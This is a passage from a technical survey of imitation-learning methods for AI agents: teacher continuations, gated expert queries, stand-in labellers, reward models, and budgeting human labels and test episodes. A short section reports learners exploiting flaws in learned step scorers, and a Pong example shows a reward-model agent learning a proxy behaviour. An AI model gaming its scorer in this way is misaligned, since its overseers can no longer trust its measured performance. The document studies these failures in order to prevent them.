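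In that paper, Changhao Li and colleagues tested two ways for the learner and teacher to share control. In the first, a random draw decides who acts at each turn, as in DAgger's original schedule, and the teacher is picked less often over the rounds. In the second, the learner acts up to a random turn and the teacher finishes the episode, with the learner's part growing over the rounds. This second method uses AggreVaTe's handover but not its estimates of the future loss from each action. In both, the teacher labels every state, including those where the learner acts.

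The learners had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model for writing code. The learners trained on 2,338 software repair tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check each repair. The results cover 466 of the 500 because the other 34 failed to build.

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
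|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random draw at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The random draw did best, beating distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller learner, or about 18 of 466 problems, and by 3.6 points for the larger one. If the two agents' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so either lead alone could be due to chance. The methods rank in the same order for both learners, which is more convincing evidence. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak because that method trained on only 293 of the tasks.

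Cloning taught the 4B learner, in large part, to submit a repair at all. The share of problems for which it submitted one rose from 52% before training to 98% after cloning. The random draw left this rate unchanged, so its extra successes came from better repairs.

Changhao Li and colleagues also measured drift directly, as the negative of the average distillation score on states that the 4B learner reached. As the training data grew, drift under cloning fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. Drift stayed near 0.10 with either form of shared control.

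The comparison gave the methods the same number of episodes and updates, but it didn't equalise the amount of work the teacher did. In distillation, the teacher only reads the learner's turns. With shared control, it writes a full turn at every state, which serves only as a label when the learner acts. The results therefore show how well a learner can do with a label at every state, but not whether labelling every state is the best use of a fixed amount of teaching.

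### Counting what the teacher writes and throws away

Lauffer and colleagues use a method called on-policy expert corrections, in which the learner works alone up to a random turn and the teacher then finishes the task. The learner trains only on the teacher's turns. They keep an episode only if the repaired software passes its tests and the agent didn't get stuck repeating an action. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate over behaviour cloning by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter learner and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These gains are relative, so an agent that solved 20% of the problems would improve to about 23%.

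The filter hides part of the cost. If 40% of the teacher's attempts pass, each one that the learner trains on has taken 2.5 attempts to obtain. Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, therefore count every call to the teacher, whether or not they keep the answer. For a teacher behind a paid interface, the cost is

(new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cache price) + (output tokens × output price)

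Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier call. It typically costs about a tenth as much as new input, while output costs four to five times as much as new input.

Suppose the teacher joins an episode with a history of 20,000 tokens. It writes 500 tokens per turn, and the tools return another 500. If a new input token costs 1 unit, a previously read one 0.1 and an output token 5, the first turn costs 20,000 + 2,500 = 22,500. The second costs 2,000 for the 20,000 old tokens, 1,000 for the 1,000 new ones and 2,500 for the output, or 5,500 in total. A third turn costs 5,600. Three turns in one episode therefore cost 33,600, about half the 67,500 for one turn in each of three such episodes.

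The later turns take less expert effort but are also less relevant, because the teacher's own choices led to those states. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of making this trade-off, each starting from a learner trained on some demonstrations.

| Recipe | Episodes that the teacher continues | When it stops | What the learner trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | None, since it starts each task itself | At the end | Every turn |
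| Short continuations | All | After one to five turns | Every turn |
| Full continuations | All | At the end | Every turn |
| Successful continuations | All | At the end | Turns from attempts that succeed |
| Continued failures | Those in which the learner failed | At the end | Turns from attempts that succeed |

After one round of continuations, a fresh copy of the original model trains on them together with demonstrations.

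The teacher takes over at a turn drawn uniformly at random from the episode. Pooling the turns of all episodes and drawing from the pool would instead favor long episodes. If half the episodes last 2 turns and half last 100, 98% of the teacher's starting points would come from the long ones. Ye and colleagues show that Lauffer and colleagues' rule also favors long episodes, because it draws a turn between 1 and 31 and discards the draw if the episode ended before that turn. An agent that gets stuck searching produces long episodes, so pooling could use most of the budget on that one problem.

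For a teacher to take over at a past turn, the files normally have to be restored to their state at that turn. Ye and colleagues describe a way to avoid some of this work. Before the episode starts, they draw a turn at random between 1 and the maximum length. If the learner is still running at that turn, the teacher takes over immediately. If the episode ends earlier, they draw again from the turns that took place and restore the files. With a maximum of 50 turns, an episode that would last 20 turns needs no restoration in 40% of cases, and each of its turns is still equally likely to be chosen, with probability 1/50 + (30/50 × 1/20) = 1/20.

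### Continuations against more demonstrations

Ye and colleagues used three benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agent has at most five turns to search and answer. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the agent has up to 50 turns for a job such as finding and heating a sandwich. OpenThoughts-TB-Dev has 70 command-line tasks. The learner had 3 billion parameters for HotpotQA, 0.5 billion for ALFWorld and 8 billion for OpenThoughts-TB-Dev.

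For each benchmark, the table lists the shortest continuations that clearly improved on the initial learner and at least matched the best learner trained only on demonstrations. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Length of continuation | Gain over the initial learner | Gain over the best demonstration-only learner | Saving in teacher cost against that learner |
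|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 turns | 1.6 (1.2 to 1.9) | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Command line | 3 turns | 7.7 (1.8 to 13.7) | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 4.0 (1.5 to 6.5) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

On command-line tasks, the initial learner, trained on 1,520 demonstrations, scored 11.4%. Increasing the number of demonstrations to about 11,400 raised the score only to 13.6%, while three-turn continuations on 760 tasks raised it to 19.1%.

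It is also the least certain of the three. As the number of demonstrations grew tenfold, the demonstration-only learner scored 11.4%, 10.2%, 11.1%, 13.6% and 13.2%, and some of this variation looks like noise. The intervals cover variation between test tasks but not between training runs. Choosing the continuation length from test scores also slightly inflates the results for continuations, although Ye and colleagues chose the best demonstration-only learner the same way.

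The demonstrations remained useful after the first round. The final learner scored 14.7% when trained on 1,520 three-turn continuations alone, compared with 19.1% when trained on 760 demonstrations and 760 three-turn continuations. With about 300 of each, it scored 16.1% using three-turn continuations and 18.0% using full ones. That difference is little more than one task out of 70, so it doesn't show that small budgets favour full continuations. These smaller runs also relied on a learner trained on 1,520 demonstrations to produce the episodes.

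### How many turns the teacher should take

On command-line tasks, a single teacher turn per episode left the learner's score almost unchanged, at 11.3%. Three turns raised the score by 7.8 points and total teacher cost by 11%. Letting the teacher finish the episode added only another 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues suggest that one turn may be too short to show how to recover from a mistake. If the learner opens the wrong file, for example, the teacher might close it in one turn but would need more turns to find the right one.

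On HotpotQA, letting the teacher continue for two turns instead of one added 0.4 points and raised the cost by 29%. Two turns did about as well as continuing to the end. ALFWorld needed longer continuations. Stopping after three turns scored 3.8 points below full continuations. Stopping after five scored 1.8 points below and reduced the teacher's output by 22%, though the 1.8-point difference could be due to chance. There is no rule yet for choosing the length in advance.

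These comparisons fix the number of episodes but let the number of labels vary. On command-line tasks, one-turn continuations gave the learner at most 760 labeled turns, while three-turn continuations gave it up to 2,280, so some of the gain may come from having more labels. Ye and colleagues didn't compare three turns in each of 760 episodes with one turn in each of 2,280, which would be the relevant comparison if the budget counts labels.

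### Rejecting an episode before or after asking

Discarding the teacher's failed attempts did not clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy was 0.3 points lower on HotpotQA and 1.2 points higher on ALFWorld than when all attempts were kept, and both differences could be due to chance. Discarding them also saved no teacher effort, because the teacher had already made the attempts, though it reduced the number of tokens the learner trained on.

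Having the teacher continue only the episodes the learner failed reduced total teacher cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, because the other episodes needed no continuation. Accuracy was 0.5 points lower on HotpotQA, a small but clear loss, and 1.4 points lower on ALFWorld, which could be due to chance.

Dropping the last part of long continuations recovered most of this loss. On HotpotQA, training on only the first three teacher turns removed 1.6% of the tokens and recovered 0.3 points. On ALFWorld, training on only the first five removed 2.2% and recovered 1.4 points, although that gain may be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suspect that very long continuations come from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded, which would make its late turns poor examples.

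The teacher still had to write those late turns because the filter depends on whether the task succeeds. Continuing only the learner's failures and stopping after a few turns, without checking the outcome, would combine the two savings, but the experiments did not test this.

### Continuations against reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check answers but no teacher. On a set of 3,000 HotpotQA questions, an earlier version of the one-turn recipe produced a learner that scored 50.4%. Producing it from the initial learner took the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Two forms of reinforcement learning passed that score after 1.67 and 2.09 hours, about five times as long.

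That comparison depends on the teacher being very cheap. The 3,000 teacher turns cost $0.67, which Ye and colleagues count as two minutes of machine time. A person who spent 30 seconds on each turn would need 25 hours, and reinforcement learning would be much cheaper.

Another ALFWorld experiment compared three-turn continuations with on-policy distillation, starting both from a learner that succeeded in 71.5% of unfamiliar households. Continuations raised this to 77.2% with 0.67 hours of GPU time, while distillation reached 72.9% at best in a 9.9-hour run. Most of the extra time came from GPUs sitting idle while waiting for new episodes, and distillation used 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations. The final learner in the continuation run also trained on 64 demonstrations that the distilled learner never received. The experiment ran each method only once, so the result is weak evidence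 about distillation in general.

### Asking only about failures the teacher can solve

Zhang and colleagues address a different kind of wasted expert effort, in which the teacher attempts a task the learner failed and fails it too. Their teacher, GPT-4o, restarts the task from the beginning, so it demonstrates the task because the learner failed, rather than labeling the states the learner reached.

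Their gate works as follows:

1. After a failure, find the most similar tasks on which the teacher has already tried to help, judged by the meaning of their descriptions.
2. Average the teacher's results on them, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and giving more weight to closer matches.
3. Call the teacher if this average reaches a threshold, or if there are too few similar tasks to judge.

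If the three nearest tasks have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the teacher failed only the second, the estimate is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. When the teacher succeeds, the learner trains to prefer the teacher's actions to its own failed ones. To save computation, it uses only the teacher's turns that it is least likely to produce and its own turns that it is most likely to repeat.

The table gives average results on a stream of 125 short web tasks, such as filling in a form. The learner attempted each task once and could improve as it went along. Without any training it solved 30, and the teacher solved 84. DPO and SimPO are two versions of the preference training.

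| Method | Tasks solved | Teacher calls | Training computation (PFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, teacher called after every failure | 37.5 | 87 | 16.7 |
| DPO with the gate | 38.0 | 70.5 | 14.4 |
| DPO with the gate and selected turns | 40.5 | 65 | 8.5 |
| SimPO, teacher called after every failure | 44.5 | 76.5 | 10.9 |
| SimPO with the gate | 42.0 | 55.5 | 8.9 |
| SimPO with the gate and selected turns | 40.5 | 63.5 | 5.9 |

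Without the gate, the DPO learner could use only 44.5 of the 87 calls, because the teacher failed in the other 42.5. The gate cut the unusable calls to 28.5 and lost only 2.5 usable ones. On average across this benchmark and a second one with longer tasks, the full method made 22.6% fewer calls and used 52.1% less training computation.

The effect on success was mixed. The full method solved three more tasks than calling the expert after every failure when trained with DPO, but four fewer with SimPO. A method with no gate had the highest score in the table. The gate can also save little expert effort when the expert can solve nearly every task the learner fails.

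### When retraining costs more than the labels

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) ran DAgger almost continuously, retraining the learner after nearly every puzzle. The learner, a 9-billion-parameter model, worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules for turning one grid into another. It could request examples and submit answers, but examples and wrong answers used up a limited budget. A larger model labeled the states the learner reached.

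Training helped with puzzles based on unfamiliar rules. The learner solved 47 to 52 out of 100 per attempt, compared with 13 to 26 before training. The teacher had read a page of advice that the learner never saw, but the advice explains only part of the gain, since an untrained learner that read the page solved 22 to 33.

The teacher's 21,047 usable labels cost $71, or about a third of a cent each. Retraining cost $1,182 in GPU time, almost 17 times as much. The learner was unchanged after 152 of the 177 training phases, because no new version did better on a held-out sample of labels. In the second half of the stream, this happened in 90 of 100 phases. Lenton and colleagues conclude that the learner soon has little left to learn from a single stream of 25 rules. After training on one stream, the learner spent 29% less on unfamiliar puzzles than the untrained learner did. It spent 40% less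 after training on two people's streams, which had 50 rules between them, and 39% less after training on four. More streams also meant more labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of variety.

Lenton and colleagues may have rejected some versions that were better than they looked, because they judged each one by the probability it gave the teacher's held-out labels. Ye and colleagues tracked a similar measure for learners trained on HotpotQA demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, that measure was best after the first pass through the data, but the agent's success rate kept rising for at least two more passes. Choosing a version by that measure instead of by success on held-out questions would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

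A human expert who took 30 seconds per label would need 175 hours to provide 21,047 labels, not counting reading time. At any wage above $7 an hour, those labels would cost more than all the retraining, instead of less. Frequent retraining is therefore much easier to justify when a person does the labeling, as long as it makes each label more useful.

### What carries over to human experts

None of these studies tested human labeling, so their evidence applies directly only to teachers that don't tire, respond immediately and write out their reasoning at every turn.

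The cost of giving a teacher a long history is like the time a person spends reading it. In the earlier reading-time example, labeling five consecutive steps of an episode took 26% longer than labeling one. On the command line, three teacher turns cost 11% more than one, although that figure includes the initial demonstrations, which make the increase look smaller. It seems reasonable to infer from these figures that a person who has read 59 steps should usually label more than one, but the experiments don't show how good her second and third labels would be. The ALFWorld figures neither support nor weaken this inference, because they count only what the teacher writes, not what it reads.

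The advice to reject episodes before asking the expert is better supported, because it follows from counting the expert's time. If she takes over a task and fails, discarding her attempt doesn't recover the time she spent. But unless a test suite can identify the learner's failures, she also has to spend time picking them out.

The failure of one-turn continuations on the command line is a reason to doubt that collecting single labels will work. Labels from people may work even less well, because people would probably type a command with little or no explanation, which would give the learner less to copy. But a person can choose the turn where the episode went wrong, whereas Ye and colleagues' teacher took over at a random one.

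This amount of work is feasible for a person. Suppose she reads a turn in 10 seconds, writes one in 30 and joins each episode after 16 turns. A three-turn continuation would take her about 4 minutes, and 760 of them about 53 hours. The 1,520 initial demonstrations would take far longer, up to 270 hours if each had 32 turns and she performed a turn every 20 seconds. A team without that much time would have to get the demonstrations from a model and have the person write only the continuations. That would combine two experts who may solve the same problem differently, which none of these experiments did.

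## Using a few human labels to train a cheaper labeller

One way to make a model's labels match a person's is to train the model on hers. The person labels a small sample of states, the model learns to predict her labels, and the model then labels every state the learner visits.

Developers of language models already work this way on a large scale. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant technique for aligning these models with human goals. People rank a sample of a model's outputs, and a reward model learns to score outputs as they would. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

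For the bug-fixing agent, each round could go as follows:

1. Run the learner and record its episodes.
2. Have the person label some of the recorded states, chosen at random.
3. Compare her labels with the stand-in's, before the stand-in trains on them. The first round skips this step.
4. Add her labels to the stand-in's training data and retrain it.
5. Let the stand-in label all the other recorded states. It can also relabel those from earlier rounds, which replaces some of its old mistakes.
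6. Retrain the learner on both kinds of label.

The person returns in every round because retraining changes which states the learner reaches. If step 3 shows that the stand-in's error rate has risen, she should label more states before the learner trains again.

### How the two error rates add up

Suppose the learner disagrees with the stand-in on 2% of the states the learner reaches, and the stand-in disagrees with the person on 3% of those states. The learner can disagree with the person only where at least one of these disagreements occurs, so it disagrees with her on at most 5% of the states. It also disagrees with her on at least 1%, because the stand-in disagrees with her on 3% and the learner departs from the stand-in on only 2%.

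In a 100-step task where recovering from a mistake adds up to 2 to the loss, a 5% error rate allows an extra loss of up to 10. A learner that copied the stand-in perfectly could still have an extra loss of up to 6 because of the stand-in's own errors. Once the learner matches the stand-in this closely, giving the stand-in better human labels can help more than training the learner further on the stand-in's existing labels.

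The sum is valid only if both rates refer to the learner's current states. The stand-in is subject to distribution shift, as a behaviour-cloned policy is. Suppose it was wrong on 3% of last round's states, but the retrained learner now spends a fifth of its time in unfamiliar states, where the stand-in is wrong 30% of the time. The stand-in's error rate is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%, and the learner may disagree with the person on up to 10.4% of states.

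Measuring how often the learner disagrees with the stand-in takes no human labels, but measuring how often the stand-in disagrees with the person does. Those labels can also be used to measure directly how often the learner disagrees with the person. The first two rates are still useful because they show whether the learner or the stand-in needs more work.

A related method, from *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), limits the number of wrong labels in a round. It applies to a fixed dataset, such as the states from the round's recorded episodes. The method accepts a model's label where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and asks the expert everywhere else. It sets the threshold using a small number of expert labels and a cautious estimate of the error. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), the average error over the whole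 dataset is then at most α, with a probability that the user chooses. With 10,000 states, α = 3% and a probability of 95%, there is at most a 5% chance of more than 300 wrong labels.

The guarantee has to be established again each round because the new episodes form a new dataset. It also holds the error level fixed and lets the number of expert labels vary. Someone with exactly 500 labels must instead accept whatever error level those labels allow.

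### When a stand-in is better than training on the labels directly

A stand-in is useful when its task is easier than the learner's, or when it has knowledge or information that the learner lacks. If it has the same design, inputs and 500 labels as the learner, there is little reason to build it, because the learner could train on those labels itself.

Judging behaviour is often easier than producing it. For example, a person can recognise a backflip without being able to steer a robot through one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a simulated robot or game player was trained to earn a high predicted reward. In simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to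 the performance achieved by training on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Dividing a problem into parts can also be easier than solving it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a system to answer questions such as where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated 20 times. The expert asks the system where the item is after 10 shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after another 10. A second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses these smaller questions and combines the answers. It then uses the current system to produce answers that the system trains on.

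The system's answers to the smaller questions change as it learns, so the stand-in keeps getting new inputs and needs new expert decisions throughout training. Even so, the five tasks took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But the expert was a program with fixed rules that was always correct and consistent, and the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks this way.

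A stand-in can use human labels without being trained on them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that handle sensitive information, studies two ways of using people's notes on what an answer leaked or left out. In one, a language model reads the notes on a prompt whenever it scores a new answer to that prompt. In the other, a model trains on all the notes and then scores answers without them. DAgger produces states that nobody has annotated in every round, and only the second method could label them.

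### Keeping the stand-in up to date

In the 2017 experiments, when all the human labels came at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues therefore collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed. After an initial batch, each doubling of the training time uses the same number of comparisons. On this schedule, 500 comparisons could cover five doublings with 100 each. The frequent early comparisons give the reward model a good start, and the later ones let it adapt as the agent reaches new states.

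*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a language model with 9 billion parameters. The first collected all choices between pairs of the original model's responses before training began. The second updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, and drew new responses from the current language model. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and requested a choice between the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. If the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, for instance, this method favoured a pair with different answers over a pair with the same answer in different words.

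The second approach needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the first with 200,000. This gain is the combined effect of frequent updates, better selection of pairs and a change to the training rule that prevented performance from collapsing. Training the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model, did much worse, which suggests that the reward model helped. The paper also projects a thousandfold gain at a million choices, but this depends on extending the first approach's curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

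Other recent results also support using fresh labels. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that small, frequent batches of labels produced better and more stable reward models than large ones. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), results in later rounds were best when both responses in each comparison came from the current model.

### Learning where a cheap labeller is wrong

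Sometimes a cheap labeller already exists, such as a dictionary or a set of rules. Human labels can then teach a model where it goes wrong. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, used this idea in a version of DAgger called LEAQI, which labels sentences one word at a time:

1. If the learner is confident about a word, usually ask nobody.
2. Otherwise, use a second model, the difference classifier, to predict whether the expert would disagree with the cheap labeller.
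3. If it predicts agreement, train the learner on the cheap label.
4. If it predicts disagreement, ask the expert. Her answer trains both the learner and the difference classifier.
5. Sometimes ask the expert even when the difference classifier predicts agreement.

Without step 5, the classifier would get no feedback on the disagreements it missed. In its basic form, the rule checks a predicted agreement with the expert with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of expert labels so far and m is the number of classifier mistakes they have revealed. It checks 20% of predicted agreements after 100 labels and 3 mistakes, and 10% after 400 labels if there are still only 3 mistakes. LEAQI keeps separate counts for each type of cheap label and checks the common types more often.

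The researchers tested LEAQI on finding names in English text, finding key phrases in scientific papers and identifying parts of speech in Greek. It queried the expert less often than the other methods in all three tasks. On names and key phrases, leaving out the random checks made learning faster at first but much less accurate in the end. Even a cheap labeller that answered at random did no harm, because the classifier soon learned to ignore it. The expert was simulated, and the researchers measured its effort by the number of words it labelled, without including reading time.

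The method helps less when there are only two possible labels. If the cheap labeller is wrong about whether to undo an edit, the other option must be right, so predicting its mistakes can be as hard as learning the task.

A general language model can now replace the dictionary. In *RLTHF* (2025), it labels all the data, and a reward model trained on those labels identifies groups of items that are probably mislabeled. People correct these labels, the reward model trains again, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human labeling with much less human effort.

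*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with DAgger-style methods, using robots. A person gives one demonstration, and a program produces the rest by adapting the movements to new object positions. The program also takes over from the learner at random moments, while the person steps in only when the task is close to failure. Across four tasks, the person performed nine to ten times fewer actions than with standard methods, and average success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points.

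On a simulated basketball task, the learner eventually did better than the stand-in program. The program alone succeeded 91.7% of the time, while the learner succeeded 90.0% of the time after 30 training episodes and 97.8% after 80. But the person still had to watch every episode. The learner also couldn't act close to the objects during data collection, so the data contained none of its mistakes in the most delicate part of the task.

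### Training a stand-in to judge single steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to stand in for human labellers and judge each step of a mathematical solution. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as good, bad or neutral until they reached the first bad one. The final dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

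The project had ten rounds of labeling and retrained the stand-in between rounds. In each round, people labeled the solutions that the stand-in rated highest among those with a wrong final answer. Unless the automatic answer check was mistaken, the stand-in must have misjudged at least one step in each. These labels are good for training, but they can't provide the 3% in the error arithmetic because they come only from solutions the stand-in is known to have misjudged.

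On recent science and mathematics exam questions, choosing the best-rated of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers reached 63.8%, although its training data were different. In a smaller experiment, where the large stand-in supplied the labels instead of people, the researchers estimated that labelling convincing wrong answers was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. When they retrained the small model that selected the solutions, the process became unstable and brought no gain. They didn't use the stand-in's scores to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether a stand-in stays accurate as the learner changes.

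Many later projects did without human labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes judging a step by completing the solution from there several times and counting how often the answer is right. For the bug-fixing agent, this would mean restarting from step 12 perhaps ten times and running the test suite after each attempt. This method requires an automatic check and a lot of computation, and a sensible step may get a low score if the model can't build on it.

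Human feedback on coding agents in real use is much rarer and noisier than labels from paid annotators. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) therefore trains a critic model to predict 24 features of an agent's behaviour and any available human feedback. The features can be read from the record of an episode, so every episode provides some training data. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice between attempts mattered, picking the attempt the critic rated highest out of eight scored 15.9 points higher than picking one at random. Using the critic to decide when to stop making attempts gained 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts.

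### Mistakes that the learner can exploit

A learner trained to earn high scores may find the states where the stand-in is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on learned step scores can exploit flaws in the scoring without reasoning any better. Suppose 1% of the agent's attempts are bad repairs that the stand-in rates above every good one. The top-rated of 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of being one of these bad repairs.

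Copying action labels carries less of this risk. The learner imitates the stand-in's wrong labels, but it isn't rewarded for seeking out states that have them. Fresh human labels can also reveal an exploit after it appears, and a fixed check can prevent some exploits from the start. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes programs that check each step against a declared rule. These programs need no step labels and make no learned predictions, but they can check only what someone has specified. For example, a rule that the code must still compile won't detect an edit to the wrong file.

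### Mistakes that the learner and stand-in share

A learner and a cheaper labeller built from the same pre-trained model may make the same mistakes, as the copies in an ensemble may. If both wrongly accept a certain kind of edit, a person who labels only the states where the two disagree will never see an edit of that kind.

Labels on randomly chosen states can still reveal these mistakes, and the 5% bound holds as long as the 3% comes from such labels. Another remedy is to use labellers whose mistakes are likely to differ. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) describes earlier work in which combining crowd workers' labels with GPT-4's gave higher accuracy than either source alone. Neither remedy helps if the person consistently makes the same mistakes as the stand-in, because the stand-in learns them from her labels.

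### Agreement with the stand-in or with people

Training a learner on the stand-in labeller's labels will make it agree more with the stand-in, so we can't use that agreement to judge whether the learner has moved closer to the human expert. For example, its disagreement with the stand-in could fall from 10% to 2% while its disagreement with the expert stays at 9%.

The same problem affects the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report. Their "human" choices came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and this model also judged the final results. The experiment shows that the method learns this model's preferences efficiently. How much of the saving would remain with human labels depends on how closely the model matches people on the new responses, which the experiment didn't measure. The 2.6-fold gain in *Let's Verify Step by Step* also used a model's labels,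 but the test checked whether the chosen solutions had the right final answers, so it didn't rely on the labelling model's judgment.

For tasks without such a test, the evaluation needs human labels that neither the stand-in nor the learner has trained on. These labels must be for states that the final learner visits, since it may no longer reach the states labelled in earlier rounds.

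## Dividing a fixed number of human-labelled episodes

Suppose an overseer can have an expert label 300 episodes of the bug-fixing agent's work, each 40 steps long. Running the agent without labels takes few resources, and a test suite checks every repair. The numbers in this plan come from calculations or experiments, except those marked as judgements, which another overseer could reasonably change.

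### What the budget counts

If the expert charges by the episode, she should label all 40 steps, because the extra labels cost nothing. If she charges by the label or by the hour, it may be better for her to label a few steps from each of many episodes.

The 300 episodes have to cover demonstrations, labels on the learner's episodes and a final test. A demonstration counts as one episode here because the expert performs a whole task.

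### Why 12,000 labels are not 12,000 independent ones

Labelling every step of 300 episodes gives 12,000 labels. But if the agent opens the wrong file at step 12 and searches it for 15 steps, the expert will disagree with most of those steps for the same reason. Her 15 labels then provide little more information about the agent's overall error rate than two or three would.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

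1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of labels per episode and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same episode. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, which here are episodes. If the expert disagrees with the agent at 10% of steps overall, a ρ of 0.2 means that the rates in individual episodes have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

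With m = 40 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 8.8, so the 12,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,360 independent ones. A 95% interval around a 10% disagreement rate is then about ±1.6 points, compared with ±0.5 if all the labels were independent. Five labels from each of the 300 episodes would be equivalent to 833 independent labels, so the other 35 per episode add only about 530. The overseer can replace the assumed ρ of 0.2 with a measured value after the first round.

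The design effect applies to estimates of averages, so it is only a guide to how much a learner gains from the labels. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves that, for linear regression on data from many separate sequences, the worst-case error shrinks as if every step were independent once there are about as many sequences as input dimensions. With fewer sequences, some problems are harder. For 50 dimensions and 25 sequences, the worst-case error is about twice what it would be with independent steps, ignoring constant factors.

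That result holds only if the sequences vary enough, which may not be true for an agent that repeats one search. In another setting, *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) compared 400 observations from 400 separate trajectories with 400 from as few as 25. Extra observations from the same trajectory helped less than observations from new ones. For training a language model, 12,000 labels are probably equivalent to between 1,360 and 12,000 independent ones, but nobody can calculate the exact number.

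### How many episodes to keep for testing

The overseer should set aside part of the budget for testing before planning anything else, although the test episodes must come from the final policy.

If n randomly chosen episodes contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

| Test episodes, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
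|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the agent never fails during the test, increasing the test from 30 episodes to 60 lowers the upper limit on its failure rate by 4.6 percentage points, while adding another 40 lowers it by only 1.9. Sixty is therefore a reasonable compromise for a budget of 300, though the choice is a judgement. Even an agent that fails in only 1% of episodes has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60. If an agent fails in 6 of the 60, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 4% to 21%.

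For these limits, each episode counts as one trial, however many steps it has. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an effective sample size such as 1,360 into the exact formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur also shows why the unit needs stating. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its Claude 2 model to give a harmful response, but it had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from that figure.

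Test episodes from the same software project may also resemble one another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with 10 tasks each. Treating all 400 tasks as independent falsely showed a difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%. *GYROval* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that the usual methods for grouped data need about 50 groups. Taking each of the 60 test tasks from a different project that was not used in training avoids the problem.

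### Getting more from 60 expert verdicts

The expert should judge the test episodes even though a test suite exists, because automatic checks can miss failures. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), a simple check of the recorded status flagged only 57% of failed episodes on one benchmark and 31% on another.

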